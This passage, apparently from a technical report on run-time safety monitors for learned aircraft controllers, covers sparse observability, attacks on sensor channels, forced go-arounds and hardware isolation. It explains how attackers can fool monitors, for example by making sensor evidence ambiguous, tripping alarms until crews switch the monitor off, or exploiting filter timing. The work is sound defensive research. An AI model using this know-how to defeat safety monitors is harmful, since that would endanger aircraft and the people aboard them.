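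Fawzi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, because taking over a new one usually takes much longer than computing an estimate. Later work drops this assumption. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) proves that a system with p sensors can still correct up to ⌈p/2 − 1⌉ errors when the set of corrupted sensors changes over time, the same maximum as for a fixed set. The brackets mean rounding up, so a system with three sensors can correct one error and a system with five can correct two. *Secure Estimation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles against Adversarial Cyber Attacks* (2016) gives the same limit for drones.

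In both proofs, the engineer can choose the feedback that controls the system's motion. In the taxi example, steering that always returns the aircraft to the centreline makes its sideways speed depend on its distance from the line, so even a speed sensor gives some information about position. This works only if the steering responds to the true distance, but an aircraft under attack steers by an estimate that may be false.

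### What the switch needs to know

Al-Eryani applied this theory to run-time assurance in mobile phone networks, where a learned program shifts traffic between radio cells and a monitor must prevent overloads. Much of the monitor's data comes from phones, which an attacker can buy. If the attacker causes poor reception, the phone's report of it is accurate and passes every cryptographic check. Similarly, a camera that photographs a misleading line on a runway sends the monitor a genuine image.

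Al-Eryani proves that a monitor can guarantee safety against every attack on q channels if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. The attacker can write any values on those channels and can also influence the untrusted controller. The theorem assumes noiseless measurements and instantaneous switching. It covers only monitors that do not interrupt normal operation, meaning they hand control to the fallback only once the state has actually left the trigger set.

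The restriction on interruptions is essential, because a monitor that is free to stop the aircraft at any time can always keep it safe. Sparse observability allows the monitor to keep the aircraft safe while still letting the network work.

Al-Eryani then weakens the condition, since the monitor only needs to know the quantities that determine safety, written Hx, rather than the whole state. After any 2q channels are removed, the remaining ones must still determine Hx, even if they leave other parts of the state in doubt. For the taxiing aircraft, Hx would include the distance from the centreline, and also the speed and heading, because the stopping distance depends on them. How far the aircraft has rolled along the taxiway doesn't matter unless something is in the way.

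In a simulated ring of six radio cells, the monitor could tolerate only one corrupt channel under the original condition. The weaker condition raised that number to two when safety depended on the load in a single cell, and to three when it depended on the total load, but made no difference when safety depended on three of the cells. Al-Eryani also simulated 32 networks of different shapes and found that a condition on total load helped in 78% of them, but never in one-way chains. Landing would probably benefit less than taxiing, because a landing error in any direction can be dangerous.

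The requirement is 2q rather than q because the attacker only has to make the evidence ambiguous. Suppose the system fails the test. Some dangerous deviation then shows up on no more than 2q channels. The attacker controls half of them and makes those channels read as if nothing had happened, while the other half correctly report the deviation. The remaining channels would read the same either way. The monitor now has two explanations:

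- The system is outside the safe set, and the channels that report nothing unusual are corrupt.
- The system is inside the trigger set, and the channels that report a deviation are corrupt.

Each explanation requires at most q corrupt channels, so the monitor can't rule out either. The attacker doesn't need to hide the deviation completely. In the taxi example, the uncorrupted sensor reads 8 metres throughout.

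Al-Eryani constructed such an attack on the six-cell network, which had eight channels and could tolerate one corrupt channel. The deviation appeared on only four channels, so the attacker needed to control just two of them.

Even when the system fails the test, the attack works only if the untrusted controller can push the system along the hidden deviation and the attacker knows the system well enough to make the false readings fit. In the six-cell network, the controller could do this pushing with three or more actuators, but not with one or two. The first condition gives little protection in taxiing, because the learned network's purpose is to steer the aircraft sideways. As for the second, the attack became detectable in 76% of trials when the attacker's model had random errors of 0.5%, and in 92% when the errors were 1%. An attacker who only has to hold one of two position sensors near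 zero needs far less knowledge, so this defence could be much weaker for an aircraft.

### Five monitors under one attack

Al-Eryani ran the same noiseless attack against five monitors. In the table, a deviation of 1 is the edge of the safe set.

| Monitor | Left the safe set | Largest deviation | Switched to the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts one consistent state, which the attacker can choose | Yes, at step 16 | 52.9 | Never |
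| Fits all readings by least squares | No | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Switches as soon as the evidence is ambiguous | No | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Considers every consistent state | No | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| Considers every consistent state, but at the start of the observation period | Yes, at step 16 | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The monitor that accepted a single state did worst. When the system left the safe set, this monitor's estimate was too small by a factor of 65, and it never switched.

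Least squares, the ordinary way of combining readings, kept the system safe here because the false readings reduced the estimated deviation without hiding it. That result wouldn't hold for the taxiing aircraft with two sensors. Least squares averages the readings of two equally accurate sensors. If the attacker holds one sensor at zero, the average reaches 5.3 metres when the aircraft is 10.6 metres from the centreline, past its 10-metre bound. The attacker could stop the monitor from ever switching by making the false sensor read a large distance on the other side of the centreline.

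What Al-Eryani calls a set-valued monitor gave the best combination of safety and normal operation. It lists every state that fits the data with at most q corrupt channels, and switches if any of them is outside the trigger set. With readings of 0 and 3 metres, the taxiing aircraft may continue, because it's inside the 5.3-metre threshold whichever reading is correct. With readings of 0 and 8 metres, it must stop. A monitor that stops at any ambiguity would have stopped it in both cases.

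The guarantee holds because if the true state is in the list and every state in the list is acceptable, the true state is acceptable. This doesn't require sparse observability, but without it an attacker can put a dangerous state on the list at any time and force the monitor to switch. In the two-sensor taxi example, an attacker who makes one sensor read 8 metres can stop an aircraft that is exactly on the centreline. Al-Eryani describes the result as exchanging a hidden safety failure for a visible loss of availability.

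The last row of the table shows that the monitor also has to be quick. It needs a series of measurements to work out which channels are consistent, and the result describes the system as it was when the series began. The monitor must therefore calculate how far the system could have moved since then. The taxiing aircraft, at 5 m/s and 20 degrees from the centreline, moves sideways at 1.7 m/s, so a monitor that needs a one-second history has to allow for at least 1.7 metres of sideways movement. It should allow for more if the network could have turned the aircraft further away during that second.

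### Adding noise

Real measurements contain noise, so several nearby states will fit the data even when nobody is attacking. Al-Eryani shows how much room the monitor then needs. Let τ be the trigger threshold, and let τ₀ be a smaller limit within which the network should always be free to operate. If the noise over the observation period is at most v, the set-valued monitor never interrupts within τ₀ if, and only if,

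γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀).

The margin γ measures how clearly a safety-relevant deviation still shows up after the worst possible removal of 2q channels. If γ is 0, some such deviation is completely hidden.

Suppose the taxiing aircraft has three position sensors, one of them corrupt, and each honest reading is wrong by up to 1 metre. Any position that fits at least two readings is within 2 metres of the true one, because at least one of those readings is honest. The list of possible positions already includes the measurement error, so the designer can set the threshold at 6.3 metres instead of 5.3. The monitor will then never stop an aircraft within 4.3 metres of the centreline. A single sensor that nobody could attack would give the same two figures, so under these assumptions the two extra sensors fully offset the effect of the attack.

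In one of Al-Eryani's simulated networks, γ was 0.913 and the thresholds were 0.30 and 0.20. The network had the margin of at least 0.6 required at a noise level of 0.03. Raising the noise level to 0.1 increased the required margin to 2.0, which the network did not have, so the monitor could no longer avoid needless interruptions.

These results assume that noise never exceeds a fixed limit. Gaussian noise, the usual model, has no such limit, so there is always a small chance that an uncompromised sensor looks corrupt and the true state is removed from the list. That chance limits how strong the safety guarantee can be.

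The margin is also useful because the test for sparse observability gives a yes-or-no answer, which tiny errors in the model can change. When Al-Eryani estimated a network's behaviour from 400 samples, with an error of about 0.14%, the number of corrupt channels the network could supposedly tolerate rose from one to three. The margin at the true limit of one channel barely changed, from 0.0757 to 0.0766. Al-Eryani therefore recommends stating the smallest acceptable margin along with the number of channels.

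For example, when an aircraft is landing, an exact test might count the camera as a channel that reveals distance, because an image of a distant runway contains some information about how far away the runway is. But the camera would pass with a margin too small to be useful, since Valentin and colleagues showed that an error of a little over two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres.

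### Measurements that an attacker cannot reach

So far, the attacker could corrupt any q channels. But a designer may know that the attacker cannot reach some channels. If these trusted channels can determine the safety-relevant quantities by themselves, the monitor can ignore the others, even if every one of them is corrupt.

In the six-cell network, six channels came from phones, and the trusted channels were counters inside the base stations. The table shows how many corrupt channels the monitor could tolerate.

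| Trusted counters | If any channel may be corrupt | If only phone channels may be corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

The jump at three counters occurred because three were enough to determine the state without the phones. With two, the monitor still depended on the phones, and knowing which channels were safe did not help. The placement of the counters also mattered. The monitor could tolerate two corrupt channels when two counters were in neighbouring cells, but only one when they were on opposite sides of the ring. Al-Eryani warns against treating this as a rule, since another network could show the reverse. Designers should calculate which sensors complement one another instead of assuming that widely spaced ones do.

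One trusted position sensor would resolve the taxiing aircraft's disagreement between 0 and 8 metres, but it is much less clear which sensor to trust. Someone with a transmitter can forge satellite signals, and someone with access to the ground can change what a camera sees. Inertial sensors are harder to influence from outside the aircraft, but they can't reveal a constant offset without a trusted starting position. The F3269 label "assured" can apply to a receiver that is processing a forged signal, so the label isn't enough to show that a sensor can be trusted.

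Al-Eryani also considers a channel that an attacker can influence only up to a known amount. Such influence counts as extra noise in the formula above. For example, if engineers could show that no pattern on the ground moves a camera's position estimate by more than half a metre, the monitor could allow for that much error and keep using the camera. Nobody has established such a limit for a runway camera.

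If an attacker can reach every channel a monitor uses, the monitor can't tolerate any corruption. Al-Eryani demonstrated this with a monitor that scored learned programs by how well their reports agreed. It caught a program that was wrong, lowering its score from 1.00 to 0.02. But when an attacker fed consistent false data to all the programs, no score fell below 0.48, even though the network left its safe set. The same reasoning applies to learned monitors that examine only the camera image or the vision network's internal values. If an attacker could make the camera show anything, such a monitor would have nothing to check the image against. Physical attacks are more limited, so an image monitor may still catch many of them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

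### From radio networks to aircraft

Al-Eryani's paper is a single-author preprint that simulates small radio networks, and its code was not yet public. Its main argument doesn't depend on the simulations. The proof of sufficiency relies on an earlier theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, and the proof of necessity is short enough to check by hand. If two situations produce identical measurements, a monitor that reads only those measurements must treat them identically. This holds for aircraft as well as radio networks, however complicated they are.

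The other half, that enough sensors make the monitor both safe and usable, needs more work. Al-Eryani's model is linear, meaning that doubling a deviation doubles its effects, but an aircraft's turns and a camera's perspective aren't linear. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends sparse observability to differentially flat systems, which are nonlinear systems whose full state and control inputs engineers can calculate from a few outputs and their rates of change. It calls a state observable if no other state would produce the same measurements over a given period. Someone would have to show that the aircraft's state stays observable at every point of an approach, by a useful margin, after any 2q channels are removed.

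Another open question is whether the monitor stays safe when the set of corrupt channels changes during the attack. An attacker might jam the satellite signal first and mislead the camera later, when the runway fills more of the image. Al-Eryani reports that an attacker who changes channels can defeat systems that would survive a fixed attack, but leaves the analysis to a companion manuscript still in preparation. The earlier proofs for changing attacks are more encouraging, but they depend on a free choice of feedback, which may not be possible on an aircraft.

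The theorem also gives the condition for switching, and it assumes that the fallback works from any recoverable state. That assumption is reasonable for taxiing, because the aircraft can brake in a straight line without measuring its position. But a go-around requires measurements of attitude and speed, and sometimes knowledge of where the terrain is. If the attacker has corrupted those measurements too, a correct decision to go around may not keep the aircraft safe.

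Even the simplest version of the rule is demanding for a landing, because tolerating one corrupt source takes three separate sources for each position coordinate that matters. Satellite navigation, an instrument landing system and a camera could provide three for the sideways position. Jamming is less harmful than falsification because the monitor can detect that a source is missing. Tolerating j jammed and q falsified sources takes 2q + j + 1 sources, so an attacker who jams one and falsifies another can defeat a set of three. An aircraft that uses vision because it has lost satellite navigation has two sources left at an airport with an instrument landing system. If they disagree, the monitor cannot tell which is right, as in the earlier choice between 0 and 8 metres.

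## Can an attacker force disconnects and go-arounds, and what do they cost?

A monitor that cannot determine which of two positions is right can still keep the aircraft safe by switching to its fallback. An attacker who only wants to close a runway, or to make an airline give up on its landing system, can try to trigger that switch, and doesn't need the skill to hide an error from the monitor.

### Two ways to cause a switch

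Suppose somebody marks the pavement so that a neural network steering a taxiing aircraft misjudges the aircraft's position by 10 metres. The network steers away from the centreline. The monitor tracks the aircraft's distance from the centreline with an accurate sensor and brakes when that distance reaches its limit. This is an induced trip, in which the attack causes the network's error but the monitor and brakes work correctly.

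In a false trip, the network steers well, but the attacker has fed the monitor false data. A forged satellite signal might show the aircraft 8 metres off the centreline when it is exactly on it. The monitor relies on that signal, so it brakes the aircraft.

A perfect monitor, one that always knew the aircraft's true position, would never cause a false trip. It would not stop induced trips, and would make them more dependable for the attacker, because it would always detect when the error reached the threshold. A network that is harder to fool reduces induced trips but has no effect on false ones. The designer has to deal with both, because an attacker can trigger the switch by pushing either the aircraft or the monitor's evidence past the threshold.

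Forcing a switch is also easier than avoiding one. To pass the check on the runway's shape, an attacker has to move all four corners so that they fit a different aircraft position, whereas moving one corner far enough will fail it. Raising the network's uncertainty can push the protection level above the alert limit, which makes the system declare itself unavailable. The image monitor that Dario and colleagues tested rejected nearly every image under heavy noise, so spoiling the camera's view might be enough, without a carefully designed pattern. Nobody has tried any of these attacks on a monitored landing system.

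A hidden attack that fails can also force a fallback. In the *GUARDIAN* simulation, an independent position monitor would probably have stopped the taxiing aircraft before it left the runway. That would be far better than leaving the runway, but the stopped aircraft would still be on it.

How long an attack's effect lasts depends on how the system returns control to the network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes latched from unlatched designs. An unlatched design may return control as soon as the danger has passed, so the attacker has to keep the attack going, although the aircraft may then switch back and forth between the network and the fallback. A latched design stays with the fallback until set criteria are met, so a brief attack can have a long effect. A go-around is latched in this sense,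 because an aircraft that has begun to climb away has lost that approach even if the attack then stops.

Their analysis, for a planned flight test of a neural network that flies an aircraft in formation, also describes a second layer of switching. Safety trips on the test aircraft turn off the whole experimental system, including its run-time assurance, and return the aircraft to its ordinary flying qualities, with a safety pilot ready to take over. On an airliner the equivalent would be an autopilot disconnect, so an attacker who pushed the aircraft past the outer limits could leave a surprised pilot to fly it.

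### Why three in a row is no longer a coincidence

Suppose a monitor causes a false trip on one approach in 10,000. If the trips are independent, the chance that an aircraft has three in a row is

(1/10,000)³ = 1/10¹²,

or one in a trillion. A designer could ignore that and assume that the second approach will nearly always succeed. The assumption is reasonable for a passing cause, such as a moment of glare, which will probably have gone by the time the aircraft returns.

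An attacker will probably still be there on the next approach. If the attack trips the monitor on 90% of approaches, the chance that it does so three times in a row is 0.9³, or 73%.

The designer may reply that attacks are rare. Let q be the chance that somebody is attacking the runway when an aircraft arrives, and p the chance that the attack works on any one approach. The chance of three trips in a row is then

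P = q p³ + (1 − q)/10¹².

With an invented q of one in 100,000 and a p of 0.9, P is about seven in a million, which is seven million times the designer's figure. Nearly all of P comes from the first term, so making the monitor a hundred times less prone to ordinary false trips would leave it almost unchanged. Flight tests cannot determine q either.

On the same numbers, a crew that has had one trip should put the chance that an attack caused it at only about 8%, because ordinary false trips are more common than attacks. After two trips in a row, the chance rises to 99.9%. In practice, though, a shadow lying across the runway all afternoon could also cause both trips, so the second trip is strong evidence of a lasting cause at that airport and weaker evidence of an attacker.

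The problem grows when every arrival uses the same software. A runway with 30 approaches an hour would see an ordinary false trip about once in two weeks of continuous operation. Under an attack that works 90% of the time, 27 of the 30 aircraft would go around in the first hour. Each aircraft would need an average of

1/(1 − p)

approaches to land, which is ten when p is 0.9. A runway that can handle 30 approaches an hour would then land three aircraft. Even an attack that works half the time would halve the landing rate.

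This worst case assumes that every aircraft depends on the vulnerable network and that nobody changes anything. If a third of the arrivals used the network, about nine would go around in the first hour. Controllers would notice, and crews would ask for another kind of approach if the airport had one.

### Thirty pilots in a simulator

The aviation evidence on forced fallbacks concerns radio signals and includes no documented attack on a run-time-assured vision system in flight. Such attacks may still have happened, since few of these systems have flown and their operators might not publish an attack. Airliner warning systems are the closest comparison. Like a safety monitor, they compare measurements with a threshold, but most warn the pilot to act instead of taking control.

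Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, asked 30 airline pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 to fly a simulator while the researchers imitated radio attacks. After one practice flight, each pilot flew three flights of about half an hour, each with a different attack. The attacks came in the same order for every pilot. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when.

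The first attack set off a false "Terrain, Terrain, Pull Up" warning at about 500 feet on the approach. The second made the collision avoidance system react to aircraft that did not exist, up to ten times in a flight. When that system calculates that a collision is likely, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold vertical speed. Pilots must follow it within seconds. The third attack moved the instrument landing system's glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The aircraft stayed on the false beam and flew 107 metres too high.

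| Attack | First reaction | What the pilots did later |
|---|---|---|
| False terrain warning | 20 of 30 went around | 12 switched the warning system off |
| False traffic | All but one obeyed the instructions | 26 lowered the alert level, 11 of them to standby, which turns the system off |
| False glideslope | 26 of 30 abandoned the approach | 23 landed on the second approach and 3 on the third |

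The terrain and traffic attacks correspond to false trips, because nothing was wrong with the flight until the alarm sounded. The glideslope attack is closer to an induced trip, because the guidance did take the aircraft to the wrong place and the pilots, acting as the monitor, were right to reject it.

Pilots reacted to the terrain warning quickly and in much the same way, and many said that procedure dictated their response. Of the 30 pilots, 20 went around and ten landed, seven of them because they recognised the alarm as false. Five of those who landed mentioned the good weather, so more pilots would probably have gone around in cloud. Three of the ten said they would have gone around in a real aircraft, which would raise the number of go-arounds to 23.

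By the second approach, most of the pilots had stopped believing the terrain warning. Eleven switched it off, eight landed with it sounding, and only one went around again, then switched it off for a third attempt. Smith and colleagues conclude that the attack was good at causing a first go-around but that the effect didn't last. That is reassuring about delays but less so about safety, because a pilot who has switched off the warning no longer has its protection if the next danger is real. Most who switched it off were sure of their position over flat ground.

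The traffic attack did more harm. On average, pilots obeyed 4.5 false instructions before they reduced the alert level, and six made further manoeuvres of their own to avoid the phantom aircraft. The paper's table of responses lists two pilots who flew back to their departure airport, but its discussion gives four diversions. No checklist covered a collision avoidance system that kept reporting false traffic, so the pilots had to work out a response themselves. Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought the attack had made the flight less safe, compared with 19 for the glideslope attack and 14 for the terrain warning attack.

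The false glideslope took longer to recognise because no alarm sounded. On average, pilots began the go-around at 930 feet, just over a minute before touchdown. Most noticed the error when they could see the runway's approach lights, which show whether an aircraft is too high or too low. Nine pilots then used an approach based on satellite navigation, eight kept the sideways guidance and ignored the glideslope, six flew by eye, and the other three used radar guidance or a radio beacon. An aircraft that is using a vision network because its other landing aids have failed would have far fewer of these options.

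The study's limits could bias its results in either direction. Each pilot flew alone with general-purpose controls, and 26 of the 30 said the set-up limited them to some degree. A second pilot could have helped diagnose the problem. But the pilots also expected some kind of attack and flew in fair weather, advantages that a crew on an ordinary flight in fog would not have.

### False terrain warnings on real flights

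Airline crews now get false terrain warnings from forged satellite signals. The older part of the terrain warning system measures height with a radio altimeter, while the enhanced part looks up the aircraft's satellite position in a map of the ground. A false position or altitude may trigger a warning to climb away from terrain that isn't there. Tong and Churchill (2024), in *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials*, describe an American Airlines captain who heard "pull up!" over Pakistan while his Boeing 777 was at 32,000 feet.

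The fullest account is OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), to which 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and others contributed. It counted 41,000 flights that received forged signals between mid-July and mid-August 2024. One air traffic control centre had filed 2,021 reports of satellite interference in seven months and classed 595 of them as spoofing. Spoofing there led to 36 terrain warnings, 14 problems with collision avoidance and eight climbs not coordinated with controllers. By these figures, about one spoofing report in 17 involved a terrain warning, though crews don't report every case.

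According to OPSGROUP, go-arounds caused by spoofing have become common in the affected areas. Some begin at around 4,000 feet, but pilots usually practise them close to the runway. Simulator instructors have noticed more handling errors from the unfamiliar height. False positions have also misled the system that warns of a runway overrun. In at least one reported case, it would have prompted an unnecessary go-around if the crew had not recognised the fault. A vision monitor that uses the same satellite position could make a similar error.

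Crews have responded much as the pilots in the simulator did. Clausnitzer (2024), in *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing*, a presentation for the FAA, says pilots must either ignore the warnings or carry out the mandatory evasive manoeuvres, and cannot mute or turn down the sound. Some crews inhibit the map-based warnings in cruise where company procedures allow it. A pilot told ABC 17 News that crews sometimes use the terrain inhibit switch to silence alarms. OPSGROUP worries that crews will also start to doubt the older warnings, which forged satellite signals do not affect.

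Satellite interference can also take away automation without setting off an alarm about terrain or traffic. Boeing (2026) lists the loss of autopilot and flight-director approach capability among the effects seen on its aircraft. (A flight director shows the pilot which way to steer.) This is the closest of these cases to a forced disconnect. A crew that loses the capability well before landing can plan another approach, which is much easier than taking over at 100 feet.

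How often this happens near airports is uncertain. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, a manager at Honeywell, which sells navigation equipment, said that EASA had recorded 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach. He also said that go-arounds increase as crews notice their systems misbehaving, but the figures don't show how many of the roughly 1,500 approaches ended in one.

OPSGROUP found that, with few exceptions, states forge the signals because of regional conflicts, and it found no direct attack on a civil aircraft. The flights therefore show what an attacker could achieve and that crews can usually cope, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if someone watched one runway and chose the worst moment.

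### The alerts near Washington

On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan Washington National Airport received collision alerts when no other aircraft was nearby. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the alerts affected at least a dozen flights between 6 and 10 a.m. In a letter citing an FAA briefing, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) reported ten false resolution advisories and three go-arounds during the first week of March.

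The letter says that the FAA traced the signals to a counter-drone system the Secret Service was operating nearby. *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* (Shepardson, 2025) reports Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the Secret Service and the Navy had used the same radio band as the alerting system, despite an earlier FAA warning. The acting head of the FAA confirmed his account. The Secret Service denied carrying out any such test on that date, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

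Whoever was responsible, the case shows that false trips can cluster when they share a cause. Some pilots in the simulator study said they see at most one resolution advisory a year, so a dozen affected flights at one airport in four hours cannot be a run of independent faults. The aircraft had different crews and separate equipment, but they were all listening on the same frequency in the same place, and they were disrupted without anyone intending it.

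### Cars and ground vehicles

In experiments, falsified LiDAR data has forced road vehicles to stop. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested simulated cars with a conventional emergency braking controller, which brakes when the predicted time to a collision gets too short. A phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs. In almost three-quarters of those cases, the obstacle had been present for less than 0.3 seconds.

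The controller followed its rules, and no car collided with a phantom object. But in 38.7% of the affected runs, the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds just after the needless braking, which raises the risk of a rear-end collision. The researchers inserted the errors directly into the list of detected objects, so the result shows how the controller reacts to a phantom, but not how easily an attacker could create one.

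In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) attacked a real autonomous ground vehicle. In separate tests, they caused an emergency stop that looked exactly like an ordinary fault, a mission abort, and a collision. Their attack requires malicious software inside the LiDAR, installed either before the sensor ships or during later updates or maintenance. That takes far more access than a person beside a runway has. The emergency stop matters for aircraft because an operator who mistakes an attack for a fault will send the vehicle for repair and may face the same attack the next day.

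### What a forced fallback costs

At early 2019 prices, the fuel for one extra approach costs a few hundred dollars for either a 737-800 or a 777-200, and the delay adds to that cost. From Boeing's figures, Smith and colleagues calculate that a missed approach in a 737-800 uses 127 kg more fuel than a landing, and the second approach uses another 230 kg. For a 777-200, the figures are 399 kg and 850 kg.

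Diversions are more expensive, at £10,000 to £80,000 each, according to a UK Civil Aviation Authority estimate cited in the same paper. The paper also mentions the drone sightings that closed London Gatwick for two days in December 2018 and cost the airline easyJet £15 million. An attacker who makes every arrival go around could have a similar effect without damaging anything.

Fuel also limits how often an aircraft can try again. International standards require airline crews to protect a final reserve, which for a jet is enough to hold for 30 minutes, and to declare an emergency if they expect to land with less. If an aircraft has fuel for two approaches before it must leave for its alternate airport, and an attack works on 90% of approaches, both will fail 81% of the time. The aircraft then diverts safely, but the ones behind it divert too, possibly all to the same alternate. Some of the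 pilots in the simulator pointed out that an aircraft already low on fuel might have only one more attempt.

Most published industry estimates put the normal rate of go-arounds between one and three per thousand approaches. A Flight Safety Foundation study published in 2017 found that about one in ten go-around reports described a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. At two go-arounds per thousand approaches, a runway handling 30 approaches an hour around the clock would have about one potentially hazardous go-around a week. If an attacker forced 27 go-arounds in an hour, the same share would mean two or three in that hour.

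That calculation is rough. Crews may be more likely to report a go-around that went badly, which would make the true share smaller. But forced go-arounds might be more dangerous than ordinary ones, because several aircraft could climb at once. OPSGROUP notes that controllers keep the airspace clear above the usual missed approach path, but not above every point where a false warning might make an aircraft climb. While a crew is responding to a terrain warning, the aircraft's collision avoidance system also stops issuing instructions.

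A disconnect near the ground raises the different problem of how quickly the pilot can respond. The simulator study gives an indirect estimate. The terrain alarm sounded between 450 and 500 feet, and the aircraft that went around reached an average lowest height of 404 feet. At a normal descent rate of 700 feet per minute, descending from the alarm height to 404 feet takes about four to eight seconds. These pilots were alert and had a drilled response to a loud alarm. At the same rate, an aircraft at 50 feet would reach the ground in about four seconds, so a pilot who took over there would have to land or touch down during the go-around. That may be easy in clear weather, but in fog the pilot may see nothing to steer by when the autopilot disconnects.

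EASA's certification rules for landing in poor visibility allow no more than 5% of approaches to end in a go-around below 500 feet because the landing system fails or performs unsatisfactorily. A vision system approved for such landings would presumably have to meet a similar limit, whereas F3269 only advises designers to keep false alarms acceptable. But applicants show compliance with tests and simulations of normal operations, so a system that goes around on 1% of ordinary approaches would pass even if somebody with a bright light could raise that to 100% at one airport.

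### When the protection causes the injuries

These costs hold only if the fallback is harmless. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising normally from Singapore to Perth when its flight control computers twice pushed the nose down. People and loose objects hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one of the aircraft's three air data units had started sending false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so the computers are programmed to lower the nose to prevent that. A filter rejected a single spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but a second spike at the end of that period could get through. When one did, the computers lowered the nose even though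 the aircraft wasn't stalling.

Flight 72 was not attacked, and such failures are extremely rare. The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. But the dangerous pattern was simple, two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and an attacker who could write false data to the computers and knew about the filter could produce it deliberately. The designers of Auto GCAS also feared bad data, and preferred no recovery at all to one based on it.

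A go-around is much gentler than that dive, and passengers on approach are wearing seat belts. The dive is a closer comparison for a monitor that works in cruise, or for one that commands a violent manoeuvre near other aircraft. The hazard analysis by Hobbs, Heiner and their colleagues lists four ways a control action can be unsafe: providing it in the wrong situation, failing to provide it when needed, timing it badly, or continuing it for too long or too short a time. A proof that the fallback keeps an aircraft within its bounds when its state is measured correctly best covers the failure to provide an action when needed. An attacker who forces a fallback is trying to make the system provide one in the wrong situation or at the wrong time.

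### Is a go-around simply a normal manoeuvre?

Many pilots would object that a forced go-around is an ordinary event. Crews train for go-arounds, airlines encourage them when an approach goes wrong, and the aircraft is safer climbing away than landing on bad guidance. The evidence supports much of this. All 30 pilots in the simulator handled all three attacks without a major incident, most had solved the landing problems by the second approach, and fewer than half thought the terrain warning had made the flight less safe. If the only alternatives are a needless go-around and a landing in a field, a monitor should always trigger the go-around.

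The objection is strongest for a single aircraft with fuel, good weather and a crew that expects to go around. IATA's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain*, guidance from the airlines' trade association, says that a safe go-around requires advance preparation and a comprehensive crew briefing. A false warning at 4,000 feet makes the crew go around, perhaps without having briefed it, at a height where they may never have practised it. The go-around is also more serious if the next ten aircraft go around too, because the missed approach procedure and the fuel plan both assume that most other aircraft will land.

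Repeated warnings can also lead crews to stop using the monitor. In the simulator, many pilots turned the warning systems down or off after obeying the terrain warning once and the traffic warnings four or five times. A crew that did the same to a landing monitor but kept following the vision network would be relying on the part of the system that nobody could certify, without the assured part. An attacker might force needless go-arounds until the crew turned the monitor off, then introduce an error that it would have caught.

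An aircraft without a pilot has nobody to lose patience with the monitor in this way, but also nobody to look out of the window, decide that the warning is false and land. If its fallback is to go around whenever the monitor trips, it will keep going around until the attack stops or its fuel plan requires it to divert. If no alternate is within range, the needless go-arounds become a danger to the aircraft.

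## Which design changes help against an attacker?

An attacker can cause harm that the monitor misses, cause a real error that trips the monitor, or trip the monitor when nothing is wrong. Most design changes help with one or two of these problems, and some make another worse.

### Separate hardware

Early Simplex systems ran the untrusted controller, the safety controller and the switching logic on one computer. Mohan and colleagues point out that the safety guarantee then also depends on the operating system. Malicious code that took over the operating system could alter the switching logic or stop the safety controller from running.

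*The System-Level Simplex Architecture* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) solves this by moving the safety controller and switching logic to a separate chip with configurable circuits, called a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). The researchers tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart must keep upright. They report that it withstood faults they deliberately put into the controller and the operating system.

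Mohan's group built S3A on this design after the discovery of Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged industrial motors. Stuxnet ran one motor at 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz, although its normal range was 807 to 1,210 Hz. Meanwhile, the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

S3A uses the FPGA to monitor both the pendulum and the timing of the control program. Each step of the program normally takes 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds, and the FPGA switches to the safety controller if a step takes less than 4.6 or more than 5.7. It can therefore detect added code within 5.7 microseconds. When the FPGA monitored only the pendulum, it took five control steps, or 100 milliseconds, to detect an attacker trying to topple the rod as fast as possible.

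The timing check would be much weaker for a vision network, because it needs a program that takes almost the same time at every step. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) measured response times from 0.29 to 3.98 milliseconds for a small neural network running under Linux. Malicious code could run for a long time without pushing the response time outside that range, and a misleading pattern on a runway probably wouldn't change the timing.

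Running the monitor on separate hardware also helps only if the monitor checks what the attack changes. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that S3A would have let Stuxnet's commands through if its switching logic hadn't monitored the motor's frequency.

### Containers and virtual machines

A small aircraft may not have room for a second computer. Chen, Feng and colleagues therefore separated the two controllers on a single Raspberry Pi aboard a quadcopter (*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, 2018). The untrusted controller ran in a container, a software compartment in which the operating system limits a program's access to the processor, memory and network. The safety controller and monitor ran outside it.

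They attacked the quadcopter from inside the container while it was flying:

- A program that flooded the memory with requests made the quadcopter crash. With a limit on the container's memory traffic, the quadcopter wobbled and then steadied itself.
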